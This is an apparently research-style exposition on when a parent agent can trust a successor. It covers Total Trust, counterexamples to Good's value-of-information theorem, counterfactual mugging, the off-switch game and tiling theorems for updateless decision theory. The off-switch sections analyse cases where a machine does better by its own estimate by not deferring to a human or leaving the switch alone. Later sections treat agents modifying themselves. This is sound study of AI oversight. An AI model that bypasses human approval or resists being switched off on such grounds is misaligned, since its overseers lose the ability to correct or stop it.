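A successor can choose A and still expect A to be worth more than "whatever the successor chooses", but only if it is modest, meaning that it is unsure of its own probabilities. A modest successor thinks it might be in another state, where the successor would choose something else. If the successor knows its own probabilities, the argument reaches a contradiction at its first step.

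The theorem gives the parent a lower bound on the expected utility of letting the successor choose, without requiring a shared prior. Suppose the successor maximises expected utility and, in every state, expects at least t from the action it picks. If we add an imaginary option that always yields exactly t, the successor's choices are still optimal by its own probabilities, so a parent that totally trusts it expects at least t from letting it choose. In the reservoir example, the successor's estimates for its chosen actions are 5.8 and 8, so the parent expects at least 5.8.

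Total Trust is equivalent to Reflection if the successor is certain of its own probabilities and the parent trusts it about every quantity. The inequality in Total Trust relaxes Reflection when the successor is modest, meaning uncertain of its own probabilities, or when the parent trusts it about only some questions.

### Why the parent must trust it about every quantity

Checking only the successor's estimate for each option on the menu would be easier for the parent but not enough, even if the estimates are exactly right on average.

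Suppose a successor must choose between planting wheat and barley after a soil test, and the parent thinks a poor result and a good one are equally likely. The successor takes the result into account when it evaluates barley but wrongly ignores it when it evaluates wheat.

| Soil test | Successor's estimate for wheat | Parent's, given the test | Successor's estimate for barley | Parent's, given the test | Successor plants |
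|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Wheat |
| Good | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | Barley |

If the parent learns only that the successor expects 6 from wheat, it also expects 6, the average of 4 and 8. If it learns that the successor expects 5 or 7 from barley, it expects the same. So Reflection and the threshold condition both hold for each crop separately. But the successor plants wheat when wheat is worth 4 and barley when barley is worth 7, for an expected utility of 5.5. The parent would get 6 by planting either crop without a test. With t at 6, the successor's estimate for its chosen crop always passes, but the parent is not guaranteed an expected utility of at least 6.

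The failure appears in a quantity the parent did not check, the utility of wheat minus the utility of barley. After a poor test, the successor expects this difference to be 1 and the parent expects it to be −1. Because a choice depends on comparing options, trusting the successor's estimate for each crop separately does not protect the parent from a bad choice.

Even trusting the successor about the probability of every claim is not enough. Dorst earlier proposed a condition called *Trust*, which applies the threshold rule to every claim q given any other claim p. If the parent learns that p is true and that the successor's probability for q given p is at least t, the parent's own probability for q must also be at least t. Dorst conjectured that this was equivalent to valuing the expert. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson found a counterexample with three states, in which the successor can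 accept a gamble or decline it for a payoff of 0.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the gamble | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Parent's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Successor's probabilities in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Successor's probabilities in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Successor's probabilities in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

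The parent satisfies Trust, but the successor accepts the gamble in every state, so the parent expects to lose 0.26. This change of opinion also fails Huttegger's test, because the parent's probability function is not a weighted average of the successor's possible ones. The gamble has positive expected value under each of those, and so under any weighted average of them, but negative expected value under the parent's.

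### Trust on a single question

A parent that needs to trust a successor about rivers but not about share prices can restrict Total Trust to quantities that depend on a particular question. *Local Trust*, a post in a series based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, illustrates this with a weather forecaster, Alice. Your probability of rain becomes 0.75 when you learn that hers is at least 0.75, but 0.70 when you learn that hers is exactly 0.75, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You can totally trust her about rain without satisfying Reflection, even if she is certain of her own probabilities.

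Suppose a bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it does not. Alice takes it whenever her probability of rain is at least 0.75. Across the days she bets, you think the chance of rain is 0.75, so you expect an average gain of 0.75 × 28 − 0.25 × 72 = $3 and would rather let her decide than never bet. But on days when her probability is exactly 0.75, you think the chance is only 0.70, so you expect her to lose $2. If you could hear her forecast first, you would do better by declining the bet on those days. A parent that leaves before the successor reports cannot do this.

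For limited questions, Dorst and colleagues proved only one direction of the equivalence theorem, that someone who values an expert on a question must totally trust the expert on it. A parent would need the converse for a guarantee, that someone who totally trusts an expert on a question must value the expert on it, but they only conjectured this.

### Where the trust could come from

One source of this trust is a shared prior. If the successor starts with the parent's prior, knows its own probabilities and conditions on true evidence, Briggs's conditions hold, so the parent satisfies Reflection and therefore Total Trust. The parent still has to establish that the successor has this prior, and Huttegger gives a test that can refute it. Two agents' lists of possible probability functions could have come from a common prior exactly when no gamble looks profitable under every function in one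 list and unprofitable under every function in the other, so finding such a gamble rules out a common prior. Passing the test does not prove that the successor learned anything, and the successor that always bets on the wrong state also passes.

A track record could expose the overconfident successor. If actions it rated at 9 had produced an average of 5 over many nights, the parent would know to discount its reports. Rare failures are harder to detect. A successor that fails independently in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If each failure lowers utility by 1,000, the average loss is 10 per decision. The record also covers only the kinds of decision the successor has already faced, while Total Trust applies to every quantity.

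How the parent scores the record also matters. Dorst and colleagues prove that a parent has Total Trust in its successor exactly when it expects the successor's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if an agent always expects its own estimate to score better than any other particular number. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Expecting the successor to do well on the Brier score alone is not enough for Total Trust.

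In one of their examples with three states, the parent's probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The successor gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 in both of the first two states, and in the third it has the same probabilities as the parent. The parent expects the successor to have a better Brier score on every claim. But if the parent learned that the successor gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, it would give state 1 only 0.8. The successor would accept a bet on state 1 that wins 15 or loses 85, and the parent would expect to lose 5 whenever the successor accepted.

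Inspecting the design can show how the successor updates its beliefs, which sensors it uses and whether it maximises the parent's utility. That it maximises the parent's utility needs a separate proof, because Total Trust concerns only the successor's judgement.

Inspection could also establish Total Trust directly. The definition refers to infinitely many quantities, but Dorst and colleagues reduce it to two conditions on a finite list of the probability functions the successor might have. First, the parent's probabilities must be a weighted average of those functions. Second, each function must be a weighted average of what it would become if the successor learned that it was the right one, and the other functions to which the successor gives some probability of being right.

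A small change in the successor's probabilities can determine whether the second condition holds. In another of their examples, the parent thinks three states equally likely, and the successor always gives the true state a probability of 1/2. In states 1 and 3 it divides the rest equally. In state 2 it gives 5/16 to state 1 and 3/16 to state 3, and the parent totally trusts it. If those two figures were 6/16 and 2/16, no parent could totally trust it. A gamble that pays 5 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and −10 in state 3 shows why. With the altered figures, the successor would expect to gain 0.125 from this gamble in state 2 and to lose in the other two states. It would therefore accept the gamble only in state 2, where the gamble loses 1.

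To use this test, the parent must list every probability function the successor might have, accurately enough to notice a difference of 1/16. With that list and a menu of options, the parent could work out what the successor would choose in each state. The Vingean principle rules out relying on such predictions when the successor is much more capable than the parent.

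## When a better-informed successor does worse by the parent's own estimate

A successor that shares the parent's goals and prior and updates honestly can still have a lower expected utility because it knows more. By Good's theorem, free information never lowers a maximiser's expected utility, but this result depends on conditions that can each fail.

### Evidence that overlaps

Good's proof assumes that the things an agent might learn form a *partition*, so that exactly one of them is true. Ahmed and Salow break this condition with a clock that has one hand and no markings. The hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and the parent thinks they are equally likely. The successor can see the hand but place it only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the successor learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it points at 52, the successor learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53.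 Both claims are true when the hand is at 52 or 53, so the things the successor might learn do not form a partition.

Two bets cost 60 cents each. ODD pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it is at an even number. An agent that hasn't looked at the hand expects to lose 10 cents on either bet, so it buys neither.

Suppose the successor looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so the successor gives EVEN a probability of 2/3 and buys it, expecting to gain about 7 cents. Because 53 is odd, it loses 60 cents. If the hand is at an even number, the successor buys ODD and also loses 60 cents. The parent can foresee this loss wherever the hand points, even though the successor has the parent's prior, learns only truths and conditions on them correctly.

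The successor cannot correct itself because its eyesight is too imprecise for it to know exactly what it has learned. If it knew that its evidence was "52, 53 or 54", it could infer that the hand was at 53, the only position that produces this evidence.

One objection is that an agent can always tell what its evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude like "look before you leap" should not depend on it. Whether an artificial successor can tell depends on its design. If a program can read its stored range, "52 to 54", it can work out the exact position, and the problem disappears. A successor that cannot inspect all of its workings cannot rely on this.

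Another objection is that an agent cannot act on a probability it doesn't know it has. Ahmed and Salow reply that Chrysippus' dog acts rationally without knowing anything about its own beliefs when it smells that its quarry took neither of two paths and sets off down the third. They also describe a clock that gives the successor a slightly longer view of odd positions, long enough to identify them exactly. The successor then buys ODD whatever it sees, and knows that it will, but the parent still expects to lose 10 cents.

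The example depends on how the successor spreads its probabilities. If it gave the true position 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, looking would help. When each neighbour gets more than 0.25, looking does worse by the parent's estimate for some price of the bets.

Total Trust fails here because the parent knows that ODD loses whenever the successor thinks it will probably win. Yet the parent's probabilities are an equal-weight average of those the successor might end up with, so this successor passes Huttegger's test.

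### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with "make your act depend on the answer to a question", a principle they call *Conditionality*. Suppose an agent can bet on heads or tails, and a computer can make the bet depend on whether it rains, without the agent having to learn whether it did. The agent has four options: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, or tails only if it rains. These include the original two, so the best of the four is at least as good as the best of the two.

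In the clock example, the parent could install a mechanism that buys ODD when the middle of the successor's visible range is odd and EVEN when it is even. This mechanism gains 40 cents every time, while a successor that follows its own judgement after the same glance loses 60 cents.

Conditionality is safer than Good's theorem because the parent uses its own estimates to choose the whole pattern of responses in advance. This also makes it less useful as advice, because a parent can write a rule for 60 positions but not for every situation a capable successor might face.

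The principle also holds when agents violate another of Good's conditions, that they maximise expected utility. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with the Allais paradox, in which a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100 and the payoffs are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

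Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Suppose a parent does too, and its successor learns whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, A and C offer the same prospects, as do B and D, so the successor must rank the two pairs alike. In at least one pair, it is therefore willing to take the option the parent rejected. If the number is above 11, the successor is indifferent within each pair, so this outcome brings no compensating benefit. Ahmed and Salow take no side on whether such preferences are rational. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have them, so a parent that maximises expected utility can ignore this case.

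### Information that spoils an outcome

Good also assumes that learning something doesn't change how good the outcomes are. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. For illustration, suppose the novel is worth 10 if the reader doesn't know the ending and 3 if they do, while the biography is worth 6 either way. The reader gets 10 by picking the novel without finding out, but only 6 after finding out, because the biography is then the better choice.

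Good's formula doesn't capture this because it represents learning the plot as conditioning on the plot. Given that the butler did it, the novel is still worth 10, since the reader's enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is. Its value drops to 3 only given that the reader *knows* the butler did it. Schwarz argues that, in general, whoever learns an answer also learns that they know it. Once we include that extra fact, the things the agent might learn no longer cover every case, because they leave out the case in which the agent never finds out.

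A reader's comment on Schwarz's post suggests that reading the novel in suspense is a different act from reading it with the ending known. This is reasonable, but Good's theorem still doesn't apply. Under that description, learning the ending makes the best act unavailable, and Good's proof requires that act to remain available.

A threshold guarantee can still hold in such a case. If the successor correctly values the novel at 3 once it knows the ending, it will choose the biography, and a guarantee of 6 holds. But the parent can no longer prove that the successor will achieve at least the 10 available from the parent's present options.

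### Information that changes what others do

Other people may treat a successor differently because it is informed. Suppose a parent owns a sealed crate that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to it. The crate is worth 0 or 14 to a buyer in the same two cases, so the buyer values it at 7 on average and offers 6. A successor that hasn't looked inside accepts, and the parent gets 6. If the buyer knows that the successor has looked, the buyer makes no offer, because the successor would sell at 6 only when the crate was worthless. The parent then keeps the crate, which is worth 5 on average, so it expects 1 less than if the successor hadn't looked. The same adverse selection prevents trade in Akerlof's used-car market.

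In Schwarz's *Rain* case, a reliable predictor has guessed whether the agent will look out of the window to check the weather. If the predictor expected it to look, she put $1 in a black box and nothing in a white one. If she didn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects 0.5 × $2 = $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected it to look, so it takes the black box. By the agent's original probabilities, taking the black box is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

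This calculation uses *causal decision theory*, which values an act by what it would cause and so treats the contents of the boxes as already settled. The harm comes from what the agent learns about the prediction by noticing that it has looked, and the weather itself doesn't matter.

In *Middle Knowledge*, another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone then offers the agent a note naming the box with the money, and the agent thinks the note is right with probability 0.9. The agent would get $1 without reading the note, but if it reads the note it will follow the advice, so it expects only $0.90.

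The agent may give each named box a probability of only 0.5 of holding the dollar, which makes the note look valuable. But "whichever box I would take uninformed" holds the dollar for certain. In Good's proof, the value of choosing now is that of the best named option, $0.50, but the agent would actually get $1. The same difference between a named option and "whichever one would be chosen" favoured the informed successor in the example of the lock with 100 codes, but here it favours the uninformed one.

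Schwarz's remaining case is a problem for *evidential decision theory*, which values an act by the outcome the agent would expect if it learned that it had performed the act. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expects the agent to leave a second box, which contains $1,000. Suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box first. Whatever it sees, taking both boxes then gains it an extra $1,000, so it will take both, and the predictor will have foreseen this. An agent that looks should therefore expect to find the opaque box empty, so by evidential decision theory it is better not to look.

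### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor may also respond to what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes such a case, which Demski and colleagues restate with smaller sums. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules.

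Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has one of $0. A parent would therefore like its successor to pay.

Suppose the successor sees the coin land heads and maximises expected utility given what it knows. It can no longer win the $100, so paying would only lose it $10, and it refuses. Omega can predict this refusal, so it would give the successor nothing if the coin landed tails. The successor's policy is therefore worth 0, which misses a threshold of 40 that a policy of paying would meet.

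The threshold theorem doesn't help because it assumes the outcome in each branch depends only on what the successor does in that branch. Here the payoff on tails depends on the response to heads. The successor therefore has the worse policy even though it makes the best choice in each branch considered separately.

The parent could bind the successor with a contract. Nesov suggests one with a third party, under which the agent loses more by refusing to pay than by paying. With the sums used here, any penalty above $10 would be enough. The successor would then pay Omega and avoid the penalty, so the parent would get its $45. But Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, which is too late to sign a contract. Similarly, a parent can't arrange contracts for games it hasn't thought of. It would have to change how the successor makes decisions in general, for example by making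 it updateless, so that it responds to each observation according to the policy that had the highest expected utility before the observation.

Updating on a fact is harmless when the predictor also takes that fact as given. Demski and colleagues describe a version with a coin of unknown bias, in which the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers what the agent would do given those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, h. Paying then has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers how likely the agent would be to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see.

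### Unfair and unusual environments

One objection is that these environments are unfair. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is. A fair environment may penalize an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Formally, they require that a policy's utility depend only on the behaviour it produces. Counterfactual mugging meets this requirement because Omega rewards any agent that would pay, however it reasons. The objection therefore doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, which is the most damaging case.

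A better objection is that the environments are unusual, though this is easy to exaggerate because Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. If it predicts correctly with probability q, paying is worth 0.5 × (100q − 10) and refusing is worth 0.5 × 100(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.55. People often judge one another's character at least that accurately.

A comment on Nesov's post gives a more everyday version. Your neighbour spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, picks the wrong one and asks you to repay the money. Other commenters point out that your continuing relationship with the neighbour is an ordinary reason to pay, and that the neighbour might have given you the winnings anyway. The sealed crate example requires only a buyer who knows that the successor has looked, without a predictor or a continuing relationship.

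Commenters also imagine a second being that pays $100 to agents who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent will meet this being with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth 45(1 − p) and refusing 100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, about 0.31. A parent that binds its successor therefore needs some idea of which predictors the successor is likely to meet. If the parent thinks such encounters are rare and the losses from them are limited, it can accept the risk. For example, a 0.01 chance of losing 45 lowers expected utility by only 0.45.

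### Blaming the decision rule

Another reply is that the successor does worse because of its decision rule, not its knowledge. This is right about counterfactual mugging, since a successor that saw the coin and paid anyway would know just as much and have a policy worth $45. The point is clearer in a symmetric version, where Omega asks for $10 on either side of the coin, then pays $100 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays ends up with $90 whichever way the coin falls, while one that reasons only from the side it has seen refuses and gets nothing either way.

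The reply works less well in other cases. No decision rule can restore the suspense of a novel whose ending the reader already knows. In the crate example, a successor that would sell whatever it found inside could keep the buyer's offer, but only if the buyer could verify that it would sell. In the clock example, a better rule exists, but the successor cannot follow it without knowing what its evidence is.

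Even where the reply is correct, it gives the parent no guarantee. In counterfactual mugging, a successor that has the parent's goal and prior, updates honestly and maximises expected utility at each step can still do worse by the parent's own estimate. The parent must either check that the outcome in each branch depends only on what the successor does in that branch, or use a successor with a different decision rule.

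### Keeping the successor ignorant

The parent could also restrict what the successor learns. It could cover the clock, hide the plot summary, keep the crate sealed or throw away the note. This works in each of those cases and needs no new decision theory.

In counterfactual mugging, however, the request for $10 reveals that the coin landed heads. The parent would have to prevent the successor from understanding the request, or get its answer before the toss. In the crate example, the successor's ignorance helps only if the buyer believes the ignorance is real. A successor that reasons well is also hard to keep ignorant, because it may infer the hidden fact from other facts it needs for its work.

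Restricting what the successor observes can also lower expected utility. The reservoir gauge raised it by 2.1, and a parent that blocked every observation that might do harm would lose gains like this one. To block only the harmful observations, the parent would have to predict how the successor would use each piece of information.

### The off-switch game

A machine faces the same problem as the parent when it must decide whether to defer to a human who knows more than it does about what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is.

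Let U be the action's utility to the human, where switching the machine off has utility 0. A rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is at least 0, so the expected utility of deferring is the average of U with negative values replaced by 0. This is never less than the machine could get by deciding alone, and it is more if U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has non-negative value.

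*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) examines this analogy using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6 and then gets 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, with an expected utility of 40.5 compared with 40 for booking at once.

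Neth argues that the result depends on strong assumptions, including Good's. Rob must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by conditioning. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can at best approximate it. If Rob gives any probability to updating in some other way, maximising expected utility requires it to turn down free information in some situations.

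Rob must also be able to read Alice's preferences correctly. Suppose that with probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she wants, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception. With the range from −10 to 90, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 0.012, and Rob then expects to do better by booking without asking. The same happens for any ε above 0 if Rob is confident enough that Alice wants the hotel.

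This version can satisfy every one of Good's conditions on learning. Deferring still fails because, besides learning Alice's answer, Rob gives up the option of booking if she says no. If ε is 0.02, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing her answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer.

One might reply that Rob is right not to defer to someone who may be mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They prove that a machine certain of what the human wants will defer only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

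Neth accepts that Rob's choice is rational given its prior, but points out that the prior may be strange. The game was meant to make deference safe without anyone having to specify Alice's preferences correctly. If deference depends on Rob's prior over those preferences, someone has to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. This objection is convincing against a claim of guaranteed deference, but it does not show how often a well-designed machine would refuse to defer. Neth argues that misleading signals are common but gives no estimate.

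### When each side knows something

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human and a shared payoff. In its example, the human knows which version of an operating system is running, and the machine knows whether some file-deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

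| System version | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits for permission, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the machine runs old code at once and waits only when the code is new, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human can then infer from the wait that the code is new. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if its observations add no information about the situation to the human's.

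If both sides use the best possible pair of policies, giving either side more information never lowers the payoff. Garber and colleagues also prove that more information can lower the payoff when the human ignores what the machine's choice reveals. The following figures, chosen for illustration, show how this can happen when the six combinations are equally likely and the machine again sees only the code.

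| System version | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2.0 | −6 | −6 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version. Running the code is worth 0.75 when the digit is 1 and −6 when it is 2, averaged over both kinds of code, so the human allows it only when the digit is 1. The machine then does best by waiting if the code is new and switching itself off if it is old. The average payoff is (4 + 4)/6, or about 1.33.

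Now suppose the human sees the full version number. On version 1.1, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human forbids it, even though the machine might be waiting only because the code is new and worth 4. The machine now does best by waiting with either kind of code, and the average payoff falls to (1 + 4)/6, or about 0.83. A human who took into account that the machine waited only with new code would allow the code on version 1.1 and keep the average payoff at 1.33.

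## Theorems on when an expected-utility maximiser leaves its successor unmodified

In counterfactual mugging, the parent gains by binding its successor with a contract, because the successor would otherwise choose in a way that forfeits the $45. The contract would be unnecessary if the successor already chose as the parent wished. Demski and colleagues sketch three theorems on when an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to change its later self.

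### Trust and thresholds

Trust again means the parent doesn't prefer to make any of a given set of modifications to its successor. The set matters because a parent that could only make harmful changes would trust almost any successor. A design tiles if an agent of that design trusts itself, in this sense, to make its later decisions.

Trust can provide a threshold guarantee, although it is not one itself. Suppose the parent knows of a modification that would bring expected utility to at least t. If it doesn't prefer that modification to leaving the successor alone, then leaving the successor alone must also have an expected utility of at least t. In the reservoir case, if an available modification would produce a policy worth 7.7, a parent that trusts its successor expects at least 7.7 from leaving it unmodified.

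### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The theorems concern *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT responds to each observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses only its response to the current observation. Let π be the agent's policy, as it appears in the agent's reasoning. After observing o, the agent takes the action a with the highest E[U | π(o) = a], calculated from its prior.

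In the reservoir case, suppose the reading is high and the agent expects to choose well at the other two readings, which contribute 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.4. Opening the gate adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, for a total of 8.6, while keeping it shut adds nothing. An agent that updated on the reading would compare 6 with 0 and also open the gate. The two methods can differ when the agent's choice in one branch affects the utility or probability of another branch, as in counterfactual mugging.

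In 2010 Dai replaced this rule with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy p with the highest E[U | π = p]. He did so because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, like the agent in the red and green button example that judged one press at a time.

Either version should reduce an agent's need to bind itself. Demski and colleagues give the example of nuclear deterrence. An agent that updates cannot credibly threaten a costly retaliation, because it gains nothing by retaliating after an attack. An updateless agent retaliates if that was the better plan to make in advance. Demski and colleagues knew of no earlier published proof that UDT tiles.

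### Choosing a whole policy in a fair world

The proof for UDT 1.1 pairs each self-modifying action with one that looks identical from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to solder. Every policy p then has an *effective policy*, eff(p), which behaves the same way without self-modification. The proof constructs eff(p) by replacing each modifying action with its non-modifying counterpart and writing the responses that the modification would have forced into the policy, repeating this until no modifying actions remain.

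Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends and gives only one result, which excludes modifications that keep undoing each other. They also assume that modifications are certain to work. The theorem needs one further assumption, *Policy Fairness*: if eff(p) = eff(q), then E[U | π = p] = E[U | π = q].

To prove Theorem 1, let m be any policy that includes self-modification. Since eff(m) modifies nothing, it is its own effective policy. So m and eff(m) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, though it may still modify itself when indifferent.

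Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. With three readings and two actions, the reservoir agent has eight policies to compare, and each further reading doubles the number. An agent that could compare them all would already know what it would do at every reading, so the theorem does not satisfy the Vingean principle. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

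### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 chooses each response only when the agent needs it, so the agent can be unable to tell now what it will choose later. But such an agent sometimes has good reason to modify itself. In the button example, it valued pressing red at $4 and pressing green at $2. If it can also press green and rig its second press to be green, that option is worth $10, so it modifies itself.

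Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases, and Theorem 2 does so by assuming *Policy Coordination*. Let c be the policy the agent follows. Policy Coordination requires that, for any policy p, if E[U | π = p] ≥ E[U | π = c], then E[U | π(o) = p(o)] ≥ E[U | π(o) = c(o)] for every observation o. If another policy is at least as good as c overall, each of its responses must also look at least as good as c's when the agent considers that response alone. The button example violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet each green press looks worse than a red one.

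Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action:

1. Suppose that at some observation o it does. Then c(o) is a modifying action, and the agent values it above every action that modifies nothing.
2. By Policy Fairness, eff(c) is as good as c overall.
3. By Policy Coordination, the response of eff(c) at o must look at least as good as c(o).
4. But eff(c) modifies nothing, which contradicts step 1.

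Demski and colleagues object that the proof relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, and the proof uses nothing about how it makes those decisions. The objection could be even stronger, because the proof applies Policy Coordination only to the policy eff(c). For that policy, the assumption amounts to the agent never valuing a modifying response above its replacement, which is nearly the theorem itself.

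### The assumptions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 replaces these assumptions with five others that refer to how the agent decides. Let V(a) be E[U | π(o) = a], the value of taking action a now. Let V(a, k) be E[U | π(o) = a and π(o′) = k], the value of taking a now and k at some other observation o′. Below, a is always an action that modifies nothing, and m is a modifying action available at o. The *argmax* of a quantity is the option that makes it largest.

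- *Limited Self-Modification*: m changes the agent's response at exactly one other observation, o′, to a fixed action f. The action f does not modify anything itself.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: V(m) = V(m̂, f), where m̂ is the harmless counterpart of m. Forcing f is worth the same as doing m̂ and choosing f anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: let J stand for "the later action in the best pair", argmaxₖ maxₐ V(a, k). Then maxₐ V(a, J) ≥ maxₖ maxₐ V(a, k).
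- *Action Coordination*: let B stand for "the later action that looks best on its own", argmaxₖ E[U | π(o′) = k]. Then P(J = B) = 1.
- *Knowledge of the Decision Procedure*: P(π(o′) = B) = 1, so the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at o′.

J and B are descriptions, like "the code the successor enters" in the lock example. The agent can be certain that it will do B without knowing which action B is, so the theorem is compatible with the Vingean principle.

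The agent that expected to press red violates Action Coordination. Its J is green, because two green presses give the highest payoff, but its B is red.

### The proof, step by step

The proof compares an arbitrary modifying action m with the best action that modifies nothing.

1. V(m) = V(m̂, f), by Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m̂, f) ≤ maxₐ V(a, f), because m̂ is one of the actions that modify nothing.
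3. maxₐ V(a, f) ≤ maxₖ maxₐ V(a, k), because f is one of the possible later actions.
4. maxₖ maxₐ V(a, k) ≤ maxₐ V(a, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. maxₐ V(a, J) = maxₐ V(a, B), by Action Coordination.
6. maxₐ V(a, B) = maxₐ V(a), by Knowledge of the Decision Procedure.

So V(m) ≤ maxₐ V(a), and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The argument works, but the published version needs some repairs. It cites "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination", which are evidently the assumptions the paper lists as Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination. The formulas in steps 2 and 3 are correct, but their explanations mix up which action is being replaced. The maxima should cover only the actions available at each observation, and J and B must break ties between best actions in the same way.

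A less obvious gap is that V(a) is undefined if the agent is certain it won't do a, because V(a) would then condition on an event with probability zero. Steps 5 and 6 therefore need every action under consideration to have positive probability. But the agent also knows that it will choose the best action at o, so it can give the others positive probability only if it hasn't yet worked out which one is best. Demski and colleagues recognise this when they explain their notation, which assumes that the agent doesn't already know the details of its own policy.

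The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations, because J and B both refer to the agent's expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using a 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and others, which lets probabilities refer to themselves without contradiction. They add that the result would still be somewhat unrealistic, because no feasible computation could implement the framework.

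### What the theorem leaves out

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of the changes a parent might want to make, such as giving the successor a new goal or replacing its whole program. A parent could have no reason to change any one response and still want to change two. Suppose the agent presses a button three times, earning $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects red from two of the presses, changing only one of them to green gains nothing, but changing both and choosing green on the remaining press would raise its payoff from $5 to $10.

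Demski and colleagues think a better theorem could relax this restriction considerably, but they expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. At any finite time, an agent that has permanently changed itself has seen only some of the consequences, so it cannot learn from experience how good such a change is.

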